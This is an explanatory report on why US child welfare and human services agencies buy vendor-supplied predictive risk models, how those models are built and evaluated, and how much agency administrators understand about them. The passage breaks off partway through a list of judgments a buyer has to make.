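# Vendor-supplied predictive tools in human services: why agencies buy them, how they perform and what administrators can judge

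## What are these tools, and who supplies them?

Predictive tools in human services are computer programs that score people by the chance of some future event, such as a child's removal from home. Human services agencies are the public bodies that run child protection, cash and food benefits, disability support and similar services. They often get these tools from a vendor, meaning any paid outside supplier, such as a company, a consultancy, a nonprofit or a university team under contract. The best-documented examples come from child protection in the United States, where the usual product is a predictive risk model. This is a statistical model, fitted to past case records, that scores how likely a person or family is to experience a particular outcome.

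People disagree sharply about these models. The Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds and oversees state child welfare programs, argued in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that they are more accurate and consistent than the forms staff fill in by hand, and take far less work. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom agencies had investigated. Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought made existing problems in the system worse. A narrower complaint is that agency leaders cannot judge what vendors sell them.

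### From a hotline call to a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive risk model at its child-abuse hotline since August 2016. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues described how they built the model's second version.

The team started with 82,211 records, each covering one child on one referral (a report of suspected abuse or neglect). The referrals dated from April 2010 to July 2014, and the team could follow the children until July 2016. They added 451 variables from county files to each record, covering earlier contact with child protection, jail and juvenile probation, mental health services, circumstances at birth and the allegation itself. They then kept only the 45,801 records in which the county had sent an investigator, fitted the model on 70 percent of those and held back the rest for testing.

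A model also needs a target outcome, the recorded event it is built to predict. Allegheny's model predicts court-ordered placement outside the home within two years of the referral. Such an event is a proxy for the harm that matters, because undiscovered abuse leaves no record and a removal reflects what officials decided as well as what happened to the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this and compared the scores with records from the local children's hospital. After a high-risk referral, the odds of a hospital encounter for injury were 1.73 times the odds after other referrals. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for other children (1.89).

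The choice of target can go wrong in ordinary ways. Allegheny's first version also predicted whether a child would be referred again after staff decided not to investigate. A child could score high on that measure because a custody dispute led to frequent calls about the same issue. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the county's process, so the model overrepresented Black children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services confirmed in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predict only removal.

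Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the children the county later removed from those it did not. The developers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, which left 126 of the 451 variables in the model. The result is in effect a weighted sum of those variables, from which the software calculates a probability of removal for each new child.

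Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about two siblings. The call screener records the allegation and the names of the children and adults. The software looks those people up in the county's data warehouse, applies the weights and converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the child records, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five percent by predicted risk. If one sibling scores 9 and the other 18, the referral gets the higher score, 18.

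The county uses score thresholds to make recommendations on some referrals. If a referral scores above 17 and includes a child aged 16 or younger, a high-risk protocol makes investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. This applies to about 24 percent of referrals. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12 years old, the county recommends not investigating. This applies to 4 percent. For the remaining 72 percent, staff see the score on a bar shaded from green to red, with no recommendation.

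The supervisor makes the decision in every case. In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, a guide for administrators that the MITRE Corporation prepared for the federal health department, Teixeira and Boyas (2017) stressed that a model helps only when an agency acts differently because of its results.

### Checklists and eligibility software

Child protection agencies were estimating risk long before they had predictive risk models. Stapleton and colleagues note that agencies have used actuarial checklists, such as Structured Decision Making, for decades. A worker answers a set list of questions about the family, each answer carries fixed points, and the total gives a risk level. Both tools make forecasts, but a checklist uses a few answers typed in by a worker, while a predictive risk model uses hundreds of fields that software pulls from existing files. A worker who wants a particular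 result can skew the answers on a checklist but cannot easily alter a ten-year-old jail record. If that record is wrong, the family cannot easily change it either.

The Administration for Children and Families says the manual forms are slow, prone to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy". It is also paying states to try predictive tools, so its comparison should be checked against independent tests.

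Eligibility software applies written rules rather than making forecasts. For example, a program may find that a household qualifies for food benefits because its income is below the limit for a family of that size. If the program makes a mistake, a claimant can in principle point to the rule and show the error. A risk score can't be checked this way. If a family scored 20 and never had a child removed, that doesn't prove the score wrong, because the model gave only a likelihood. One product can include both kinds of tool. A benefits system that also ranks claims by their likelihood of fraud contains a predictive model, even if the contract calls it something else.

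### How to read the numbers

Vendors and evaluators describe performance with a handful of measures that are easy to confuse. The definitions below use a hypothetical agency with 1,000 reports. The tool flags 250 of them as high risk, and the agency later learns which families had the target outcome.

| | Outcome occurred | Outcome did not occur | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
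| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flags: 70 of 100, or 70 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome: 70 of 250, or 28 percent.
- **False positive rate** is the share of cases without the outcome that the tool flags: 180 of 900, or 20 percent.

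In this table, 180 of the 250 flags are wrong, or 72 percent. The false positive rate is only 20 percent because it divides those 180 flags by the number of families in which nothing happened, which is much larger than the number of flags. A buyer who hears the 20 percent figure may think it means that one flag in five is wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all cases the tool classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The tool gets 790 of the 1,000 reports right, but a useless program that never flagged anyone would get 900 right.

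Precision also falls as the outcome becomes rarer, even if the tool is no worse at telling cases apart. Keep the sensitivity at 70 percent and the false positive rate at 20 percent, but let only 10 of the 1,000 families have the outcome. The tool now catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 198 others, so that about 3 flags in 100 are right. Rare events bring a further difficulty, as Teixeira and Boyas explain: a child's death from maltreatment is hard to model because there are few past examples to learn from. (Readers of their guide should know that they use "precision" for something else, the consistency of a model's results.)

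Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it applies to probabilities and not to flags. If a tool gives each of 50 families a 40 percent chance of the outcome, about 20 of them should have it. If only 10 do, the tool overstates the risk twofold, though it may still rank the families correctly. Allegheny's score of 1 to 20 is a ranking, and a score of 20 does not mean that removal is certain or even probable. An analyst needs the probabilities behind the scores to check calibration.

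Developers often summarize the quality of a ranking as the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores would give 50 percent. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported about 76 percent for the second version of their tool, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others. A supervisor cannot tell from the AUC alone how many flags will be wrong, because that also depends on the threshold and the base rate.

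These figures mean little unless they come from cases that the developers did not use to fit the model. When those cases come from the buying agency, the test is called a local validation. Even careful teams can fail to keep the test cases separate. Allegheny's developers reported an AUC of 77 to 78 percent for their first version, but later found that this was too high. They had kept each child's records together when they split the data for fitting and testing, but siblings, who share much of their family history, could end up on opposite sides of the split.

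### Three kinds of black box

Critics often call these tools black boxes, meaning that users cannot inspect how they work. The term covers three obstacles. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, says that developers often cannot explain the output of their own technology and that companies protect the technology as a trade secret. The third obstacle is that nobody has explained the tool to the people who use it, though nothing prevents this.

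Allegheny's model shows that these problems can occur separately. Its developers published the full list of predictors, so secrecy is not the problem. They also tried more complex methods, including one that combines 500 decision trees and one that combines 1,000. No one could work through a case by hand with either. They chose LASSO after weighing accuracy for the highest-risk group and for Black and other children, along with the practical work of running and checking the model. Yet a call screener who sees a number on a colored bar may know no more about where it came from than if the formula were secret. A contract can require disclosure, and a simpler model can reduce complexity, but neither will help an untrained screener.

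### The suppliers

Software companies have built some of the child welfare models. According to Stapleton and colleagues, agencies have dropped many of these models because of high error rates and proprietary secrecy.

In another arrangement, a nonprofit service provider sells the tool and a technology firm does the computing. Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, worked this way to supply the scores that Illinois stopped using in 2017, as Route Fifty reported in *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

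Research consultancies sell a wider range of services, which do not always include a model. The firm Mathematica describes two such projects in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). In Arizona, it used predictive modeling in policy planning to examine how different responses to reports might affect families. In Los Angeles County, it monitored how staff carried out a risk-scoring pilot.

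Allegheny County chose a university-based supplier. With support from a local foundation, it opened a competitive procurement in 2014 and awarded the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with members from universities in New Zealand and California, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The university was a vendor in the sense that the county paid an outside supplier. Academic suppliers have reasons to publish their methods that a company protecting a product lacks, but this does not show whether their models predict better.

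### The claim against vendors

Yan, Sage and colleagues (2021) warn that the people who run human services agencies often know little about predictive methods, and may leave decisions to vendors who make "lofty promises" of greater efficiency and lower costs. They add that vendors may deliver "black-box algorithms that under-perform", and that these algorithms often fail to account fully for the cultural context in which agencies collect the data, or for how people make and use algorithmic decisions. These warnings take up two sentences of background in *A Computational Social Science Approach to Understanding Predictors of Chafee Service Receipt*, a study of which young people in foster care receive services meant to prepare them for adult life.

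The passage joins three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The only citation for the claim that administrators lack analytic training and defer to vendors is a 2017 article by Kelly, which, according to its title, is about Illinois dropping a tool named Rapid Safety Feedback. One canceled contract cannot show how much training administrators have across the country. It is also slightly at odds with the claim that they defer to vendors, since the head of the Illinois agency judged the tool a failure and ended its use.

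The claim that the opaque tools agencies receive underperform rests on the same article, which concerns one product in one state. Yan and colleagues also don't specify what the tools underperform against. It might be the vendor's promises, an actuarial checklist, a caseworker's unaided judgment, or an open model fitted to the same records. A tool could easily do better than one of these and worse than another.

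*The tools ignore the local and cultural setting of their data and use.* Yan and colleagues cite two works for this point. *In Search of a Silver Bullet* (Church and Fairchild, 2017) discusses programmatic and ethical considerations for child welfare, including a concern that some methods may lead to discrimination. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin observed how people used algorithms at work in web journalism and criminal justice, but not in human services.

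So the support consists of an article on one state's decision, a discussion of principles and a field study of two other professions. All three date from 2017, when predictive efforts in child welfare were still in their infancy, according to Teixeira and Boyas. Yan and colleagues hedged their claims with "often" and "may", and made them in a background passage of a paper on another subject, where they did not need to prove them. The claims may well be right, but readers who see them repeated in later work with three citations could think they are better established than they are.

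### How widely agencies use them

The Administration for Children and Families reported in March 2026 that most American child welfare agencies still relied on manual tools. *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, a December 2025 article in the government technology outlet StateScoop, found only a handful of state and local agencies with these models, including Colorado, Oregon, Los Angeles County and New York City. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on the subject that month. Only four of the states present (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties that used the models.

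Oregon's place on the list may rest on county use or on old information, because the state agency had already told its employees that it would stop using its own tool, according to *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, gives a more recent list: Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; several Colorado counties, including Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer; Los Angeles County, where a pilot begun in 2021 now covers the whole county; and Idaho, which uses a model statewide. Brodsky writes for an organization that wants more agencies to adopt the models, which matters more for judging the good results the report attributes to the models than for its list of users.

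A count of agencies also doesn't show how many tools each one uses. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* reports that New York City's child protection agency started with one score in 2018 and now runs six algorithms. Agencies outside the United States are interested too. *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care*, by University of Bristol researchers, describes many local authorities turning to data linkage and predictive modeling under financial pressure and after reviews of child deaths.

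Federal money may soon add to the American list. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million for about ten projects, each worth $400,000 to $600,000. State, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies had until July 13 to apply for the first round, and work was expected to start at the end of September. Route Fifty noted in *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that many agencies would be starting from a standard set of weighted questions.

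## Why do agencies buy them?

Few American child welfare agencies use a predictive risk model, but many face conditions that make one attractive, such as public anger over a child's death, overstretched staff and a tight budget. Since late 2025 the federal government has also been urging agencies to adopt the models and helping pay for them.

### Deaths, staffing and budgets

When a child already known to an agency dies, the agency's leaders come under intense public pressure. University of Bristol researchers describe British local authorities turning to predictive modeling partly in response to reviews of such deaths. In the United States, the think tank FREOPP (2026) promotes the models by arguing that the core question is whether frontline workers should go on making "life-and-death decisions" without modern analytical tools.

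FREOPP also publishes the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a leaflet for state officials posted on the North Carolina legislature's website. The leaflet says early users have reported fewer injuries and deaths, but it cites no study. Deaths from maltreatment are so rare that a single county would need many years of records to show that a tool had reduced them. For the same reason, an agency that buys a model because a child died will usually get one that predicts something other than deaths. The leaflet recommends choosing a target outcome that happens often enough to measure, such as a repeat report or entry into foster care, and then checking the scores against serious injuries and deaths.

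Staffing is a more everyday reason. In its 2026 funding notice for predictive analytics, the Administration for Children and Families argued that professional judgment is prone to error when workers rely on it alone, particularly in agencies with high turnover and large caseloads. A new worker with 30 families has little time to read old files, and a model can draw on all of them at once. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, told StateScoop that hotline staff can't easily process so much information and that "the gut" is not good at it.

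But the information in a score does not help an agency that has nobody to send to investigate. The FAQ answers the question "Why not simply hire more caseworkers instead?" by saying, correctly, that even the best-trained professionals can only act on the information they have. A model may even add work. Allegheny County's protocol, for example, recommends investigation far more often than it recommends against it.

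The promised savings in paperwork are also uncertain, because a predictive model saves time only if staff stop filling in the manual forms. According to the FAQ, the models complement existing assessment tools and do not replace them. A buyer who expects to save time should ask which forms staff will no longer have to fill in.

An agency's finances can encourage or discourage buying a predictive tool. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana child welfare agency to need $300M state infusion* (2026) reported that the $300 million would come from a fund lawmakers had set up for likely shortfalls in child services, Medicaid and prisons. A predictive model is cheap by comparison. Indiana's federal grant to develop one is worth about $600,000 over three years, or 0.2 percent of that shortfall.

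A model also looks easy next to the other technology project many directors face, a new case management system. ASPE's *CCWIS Implementation Shows Minimal Progress* (2026), a brief from the federal health department's planning office, reports that states that want federal support for a new system first submit a plan covering work such as a needs assessment, a feasibility study and a cost-benefit analysis. According to the FAQ, states with accessible data can often take a model from concept to pilot within a year, without a major technology overhaul. That speed is a strong selling point for a director who must show progress soon, whether or not the model turns out to be useful.

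### The federal push

In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, on foster care. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families, says the order "specifically directs" the agency to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics. Alex Adams, who heads the agency, told StateScoop he hoped to make the changes within the order's 180-day timeline.

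Suppliers saw the order as a sales opportunity. The software company Binti pointed out in *Where Child Welfare Agencies Are Investing in Technology in 2026* that agency directors building a budget case now had "executive-branch language to cite". Binti described the order as promoting AI tools for recruiting foster carers, keeping them and matching them with children. Those uses are quite different from scoring parents reported to a hotline, so a director who cites the order to support a purchase should check whether it covers that tool's use.

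After the order, the Administration for Children and Families held a roundtable of child welfare directors, researchers and advocates in December 2025, and then issued the brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, dated March 5, 2026. The agency's May 2026 grant announcement dates both a year too early. The brief itself refers to the "December 2025 stakeholder roundtable", and StateScoop reported in December 2025 that the meeting had taken place that month.

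In the brief, the agency proposed using models not only for hotline calls but also to supervise open investigations, monitor families whose children remain at home, assign staff by risk and recruit foster carers. It said that findings from randomized trials and other comparison studies indicate the "potential" to improve child safety, save workers' time and reduce disparities. This claim is more careful than the FAQ's, because a tool with potential may still fail in a particular agency.

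Other incentives came at about the same time. In February 2026 the Administration for Children and Families launched a Child Welfare Technology Incubator to help states modernize their information systems (*ACF and Iowa Governor Kim Reynolds Announce Partnership*, 2026). StateScoop reported a $7 million prize competition for state innovations in child welfare. The competition was part of A Home for Every Child, a federal initiative that aims to have one foster home available for each child in care.

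The most lasting incentive may be an older one, federal matching funds. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, the federal government pays half of what states spend on certain expenses, with no overall cap, so a state would pay $500,000 for a $1 million model that qualifies. Adams urged states to use this money now rather than wait for another round of grants.

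### What the grants require

The new grants are the clearest guide to what federal officials expect of an agency that adopts a model. Each grant covers three years of work, and the agency does not have to add money. A panel scored each application out of 120 points under the funding notice from the Administration for Children and Families.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Organizational capacity | 40 |
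| Approach | 25 |
| Objectives | 15 |
| Evaluation | 10 |
| Budget | 10 |
| Alignment with the federal agency's priorities | 10 |
| Bonus for joining A Home for Every Child | 10 |

Capacity accounts for a third of the points, but a high score does not necessarily show that an agency can judge what it buys. Applicants describe the experience of the whole project team, including contractors and other partners, so an agency with no analysts could score well on the experience of its supplier's staff.

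Some other rules make this harder. An agency that passes grant money to a partner must keep a substantive role in the project beyond monitoring the partner. If these subawards exceed half of the direct costs, the agency must explain why it can't reach its goals without them. Every applicant also needs a plan to build its own capacity and to keep the main parts of the project going after the federal money ends.

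The notice's recalibration rules require each agency to explain how it will monitor its model over time and re-examine the weights of the variables, because a model fitted to old records can become less accurate as laws, reporting habits and families change. The agency must also check whether its risk thresholds suit its jurisdiction and allow for "clinical overrides", which let staff depart from the model's result. The notice sets no schedule for these checks and no minimum level of performance, so an agency could follow its plan and still keep a poor model.

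Transparency is one of the program's stated objectives, and applicants must describe how they will involve families and communities in design and oversight. Applicants do not have to publish the model's predictors, weights or test results, or tell families that a model has scored them. A series of public meetings could satisfy the reviewers even if nobody outside the agency saw the formula.

There is no rule for or against proprietary models. The word "proprietary" appears only in instructions telling applicants to mark such information in their applications so that the agency can keep it from reviewers. Federal money can therefore pay for a model whose workings the supplier keeps secret.

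The terms on bias are hard to reconcile. Applicants earn points for experience with "ethical and equity considerations", and the instructions mention bias mitigation. Yet the terms also prohibit, as far as the law allows, spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. It is unclear from the notice whether this ban covers comparing the model's errors across racial groups. The FAQ recommends testing models across demographic groups, but an agency that plans to use this grant for such tests would be wise to get a written answer first.

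Applicants also had only 46 days after the agency announced the grants on May 28, 2026, to prepare up to 90 pages, including signed agreements with every outside partner. An agency that already had a supplier or a university team was in a much better position than one that still had to compare several.

### Who won, and who will build the models

*ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (OFA Peer TA, 2026), a notice on a federal website for welfare officials, lists grants to agencies in Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. StateScoop reported that the federal agency received 21 applications from 20 jurisdictions and would pay each winner roughly $600,000. The funding notice lists further deadlines in June 2027 and June 2028, but these grants use up the $6 million, so new awards will depend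 on new money from Congress.

Each project gets about $200,000 a year. Besides the model, the winners have to set up governance and quality checks, train staff, engage communities and evaluate the results. Some projects will help staff triage hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork. Adams told StateScoop that all the projects focus on "decision support, not decision making".

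Indiana wants an algorithm that matches foster children with families because it is short of foster homes. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that nearly 11,500 children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and that the number of foster homes was falling faster than the number of children. In 2025, 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a state office because of the shortage. The algorithm would look for patterns in past placements that went well, and staff could override its matches.

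Better matching will not create more foster homes if there are too few, although faster searches and happier foster parents might help the state make the most of those it has. The records are also limited, because they show how a child fared in the home that staff chose but not how the same child would have done elsewhere. Suppose staff usually send calm children to new foster parents and troubled children to experienced ones. The new foster parents will have the better record, and a model that ignores this difference could recommend them for the children they are least prepared to help.

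The project began on September 30, 2026. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) does not name a supplier. Focal News reported that the department's confidentiality rules still limited its use of AI, but that its chief of staff, Harmony Gist, expected AI to play some part within the three years.

Idaho, which did not win a grant, planned its model before the grants existed. In December 2025 StateScoop reported that the state would start a pilot in January and expand it statewide in March. One part of the software gives hotline staff risk scores. Another shows supervisors the scores and histories of open cases, and a third maps family relationships faster than a manual search would. The article does not name a supplier for any of these parts.

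Lance McCleve, the bureau chief in charge of the project, said it also aimed to avoid unnecessary investigations and to keep families from repeatedly coming back to the agency's attention. Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *New data tools help children move to permanent homes sooner* (2026) describes a related goal of using years of case records to move children into permanent homes more quickly. It's much easier to win support for these aims than for finding more children to remove. Whether the software serves them depends on what staff do with low scores as well as high ones.

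Agencies that receive federal encouragement can still choose to build their own predictive models. Nebraska plans to develop and maintain its models itself, "rather than relying on an external vendor or proprietary system" (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, 2026). The department expects this to build lasting expertise among its staff. So far this is only a plan, and the state will need to keep the analysts it trains.

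### Buying without a full tender

Agencies can also acquire AI without a formal competition. To examine how this happens, Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and compared their answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates (*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, 2025).

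The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans toward large ones. Most of the employees worked in information technology or innovation departments, and none worked in a human services department. Child welfare agencies also usually belong to states or counties, which have their own purchasing rules. The study is good evidence that certain ways around a tender exist, but not of how often agencies use them to buy risk models.

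Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they depended on outside suppliers. At each step of a full tender, someone can ask whether the product works. The city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals and a group of employees scores them. In one city, ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for live demonstrations. Lawyers draw up a contract with the winner, and in some cities the council has to approve it.

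Agencies can skip most of these steps for small purchases. Below a certain price, which varies by city, employees can buy what they want with a government purchasing card. One procurement director explained that the limit is meant to direct attention to the riskiest projects, judged by dollar value. Dollar value is a reasonable measure of risk for office furniture, but a cheap program can do serious damage if it affects decisions about families. An official in another city said his technology department often learned of small purchases only after colleagues had made them.

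Agencies may adopt free tools without any review. Some of these tools are public online services, and others are gifts from companies, foundations or universities. Johnson and colleagues mention that the data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". One city, however, sent even donations through its central procurement review, reasoning that a gift still involves a contract and a defined piece of work.

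Cities can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, a practice known as piggybacking. This saves time, but the second buyer often accepts the existing terms. If the first buyer never asked for a local validation, the second may not get one either, even though its population may be quite different.

Agencies can also add predictive tools to systems they already have. According to the FAQ, several places introduced their models as "targeted enhancements" of this kind. An agency might be able to add a scoring feature under its current software contract without seeking new bids. Staff might see it as an ordinary upgrade even though it changes how they make decisions.

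Even a full review can fail to check whether a tool's predictions are sound. The cities' technology staff typically checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. Johnson and colleagues found that the staff did not usually ask whether a program measured what it claimed to measure, or whether its training data resembled the cases it would handle. People reviewing ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its makers intended, but a predictive model can run as intended and still be wrong about most of the families it flags.

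Three of the cities had begun to review AI separately from other purchases, so they could also examine free and inexpensive tools. Agencies have some choice in how they acquire a tool. Allegheny County, for example, held an open competition even though a foundation supported its project.

### When leaving costs too much

Once an agency has a tool, it may find it hard to leave the supplier, even if it regrets the purchase. This is called lock-in, and it can arise because switching would cost too much or because the supplier holds data or know-how that the agency lacks.

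Problems often start with the contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign contracts before they could try many AI products, and often did not renegotiate later. Several employees came to regret the terms after a tool had caused harm. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract allowed it only five support calls.

In benefits programs, lock-in can grow when the law changes. States rely on large contractors, including Deloitte, Accenture and Optum, for the software that helps decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and SNAP, which helps people buy food. In July 2025 Congress changed the rules of both programs. The law as passed gave states that had expanded Medicaid until the start of 2027 to begin checking whether many adults were working, studying or volunteering at least 80 hours a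 month. These states also had to review those adults' eligibility every six months, twice as often as before. For SNAP, the law extended work requirements to more people and required states with high payment error rates to pay part of the benefit costs from late 2027.

A state can't easily apply rules like these to a large caseload without changing its software. It could invite other companies to compete for the work, but a new supplier would have to learn the old code, move or connect the records and test everything before the deadline, while people continued to apply for benefits. The company that already maintains the system therefore has a large advantage. It sets its price knowing this, and the state has little power to refuse. A high bill is not proof of bad conduct, since the work may be difficult and Congress chose the deadline.

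These eligibility systems show how a public agency can come to depend on a supplier. Their errors and costs are not evidence about the accuracy of predictive risk models, because the systems apply written rules and make no forecasts.

The same thing can happen with a predictive model, on a smaller scale. Suppose a county buys one with a three-year grant, and the supplier keeps the weights secret. When the grant ends, the county has to pay the renewal price, persuade the supplier to hand over the model or start again. If the county owns the formula and the code that prepares the data, it can ask another team to take over. According to the FAQ, the agency should keep control of policy and oversight, while outside partners may help with technical maintenance. The contract still needs to specify who keeps the working model if the partner leaves.

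## How much do administrators know about what they are buying?

No published study appears to have tested what human services directors know about predictive tools. Researchers have studied related questions, such as whether agencies employ analysts, how prepared staff feel and whether caseworkers recognize the tools they use. They have also studied people in different roles. A director approves a purchase, a procurement officer runs the tender, a data analyst may check the product and a caseworker has to use it. Findings about one of these groups are weak evidence about the others.

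### Agency leaders

The most direct evidence on agencies as buyers is ten years old. For their federal guide, Teixeira and Boyas drew on interviews with 12 agencies, researchers and suppliers in September and October 2016. Five were the child welfare agencies of Florida, New York City, and Allegheny, Los Angeles and San Diego counties. The project team picked them because they were already using predictive analytics or considering it, so they probably knew more about it than most agencies.

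All five agencies had hired outsiders to build their first models. They lacked staff with the right skills and often couldn't match the salaries other industries would pay. Agencies that had chosen for-profit companies saw less of the work and felt less ownership of the result than those working with universities or nonprofits. None of the five could give details of cost or performance, but their contracts were still running or their software was too new to judge.

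Agencies that depend on outside analysts can also be skeptical of their claims. Those that had put models into use declined to claim success so early, and many were wary of crediting any improvement to a model without a controlled experiment. Two were preparing their own staff to take over from the vendor. Still, Teixeira and Boyas thought that some agencies expected too much too soon, and agencies asked for federal help with tenders to become better-informed customers. The interviewees also thought it unrealistic to go from a tender to a working model within a year, which is a reason for caution when a supplier offers a quick start.

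The American Public Human Services Association's *Analytic Capability Roadmap 1.0 for Human Service Agencies* (2014) gives a sense of what the field considered normal at the time, though it is committee guidance and not a survey. It sorts agencies into three levels of skill. Agencies at the lowest level do not use predictive modeling. Those at the middle level build basic models, monitor them and have someone with significant training in statistics review their statistical work. Only agencies at the top level have a data scientist, and the guidance calls for periodic retesting only at that level.

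One of the committee's two co-chairs worked for the contractor Accenture. Industry partners wrote the appendix on tenders, where they named limited staff knowledge as an obstacle to progress. They may well have been right, but companies that sell expertise have an interest in saying their customers lack it.

There is little recent evidence on what agency leaders know about these tools. In late 2025 the University of Michigan and IBM's research center held a roundtable for state and local child welfare leaders. Schwartz (2026), in *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*, reported "tremendous uncertainty" among them and very few mature uses of AI. None of the participating agencies wanted to copy Allegheny County's model, the best-known example. IBM's research center published the report, and the head of IBM's child welfare practice co-signed the foreword. The event may have attracted leaders who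 were already interested in what companies like IBM offer.

Larger studies have not measured what administrators know about the tools they buy. An assessment covered by Government Technology (2026) found most states at an early stage with AI, but it rated whole state governments. For a 2025 comment on federal AI policy, APHSA used interviews and focus groups to learn about agencies' needs and priorities. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) also planned a survey. Its draft invitation, *Appendix 1. Outreach emails* (2025), offered state leaders, local administrators and frontline staff a five-minute questionnaire about how they used AI, what guidance they needed and why some of them did not use it. The results do not appear to be public, and answers to those questions would not show whether a director knows what a false positive is.

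### Procurement officers and data staff

Researchers have paid even less attention to procurement officers. Johnson and colleagues interviewed people involved in purchasing, but in city governments rather than human services departments. Those cities mostly relied on reviews designed for ordinary software, so more training might not have led them to check whether a tool's predictions were sound.

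An analyst who produces excellent federal reports may never have tested a predictive model. Analysts also have to repair records, which takes time. Every agency in Teixeira and Boyas's study named data quality as a significant problem, and those that had set out to build a shared data warehouse needed more than two years on average. Blagg, who helps lead a national center on workforce analytics for child welfare, says that agencies' records of their own employees have often been scattered across personnel, training and case management systems, and that poor quality has limited their use to managers. An agency can therefore employ several analysts and still have nobody free to examine a vendor's model.

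### Caseworkers and supervisors

The best-known figure on staff knowledge, which is easy to misread, comes from *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), an eight-month study of a child welfare agency in the Midwest that served about 900 families. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including program directors, supervisors, case managers and data specialists. Seventeen of the 20 did not realize they were using algorithms, although they used them every day.

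These algorithms were scored assessments that staff filled in themselves, not machine-learning models from a vendor. One, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), rates a foster child's mental health needs. Another, 7ei, guides a team's discussion of how trauma has affected a child. When the researchers asked specifically about CANS, all 20 interviewees recognized it as an algorithm, though most had not used that word for it. Leaders may also fail to recognize such tools as algorithms. According to Schwartz, learning the history of scored checklists helped the roundtable's participants see that their states already used a simple kind of AI.

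The interviewees understood the faults of CANS very well. Eighteen of them knew that caseworkers adjusted the scores to get foster parents more money. The agency's leaders had also refused to combine the seven 7ei scores into a single index because they expected staff to manipulate it, a sound judgment that required no knowledge of statistics.

Staff knew less about the research evidence. They often mentioned an independent study in which 7ei had improved children's placements, but only the program director could find it.

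Vendor-supplied models can be harder to learn from experience. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Kawakami and colleagues, which found that Allegheny County's call screeners had received minimal information about how their tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of figuring it out. Any training also has to be repeated often because staff leave. Schwartz notes that turnover among Florida's child protection investigators was 64 percent in the 2023–24 fiscal year.

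*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) offers broader but less detailed evidence from a national survey of 1,179 American social workers, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Nearly two-thirds used AI in their jobs, and many reported too little training, but only 4.2 percent used predictive analytics to assess risk. Most respondents were clinicians, and only 117 were directors or managers. The survey also recorded how prepared respondents felt, which may not match how much they knew.

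### Five judgments a buyer must make

An administrator can buy a model sensibly without knowing how to build one, but someone on the agency's side has to make five judgments. An untrained buyer can make a different mistake in each.

**Is the target outcome the right one?** Buyers are likely to go wrong by trusting the product's label. A vendor may call its product a "safety score" when it predicts removals or repeat reports. The buyer should ask which recorded event the model predicts and who decides whether that event has happened. Teixeira and Boyas add that it also matters whom the model scores, because a list of children likely to be killed requires different action from a list of adults likely to kill.

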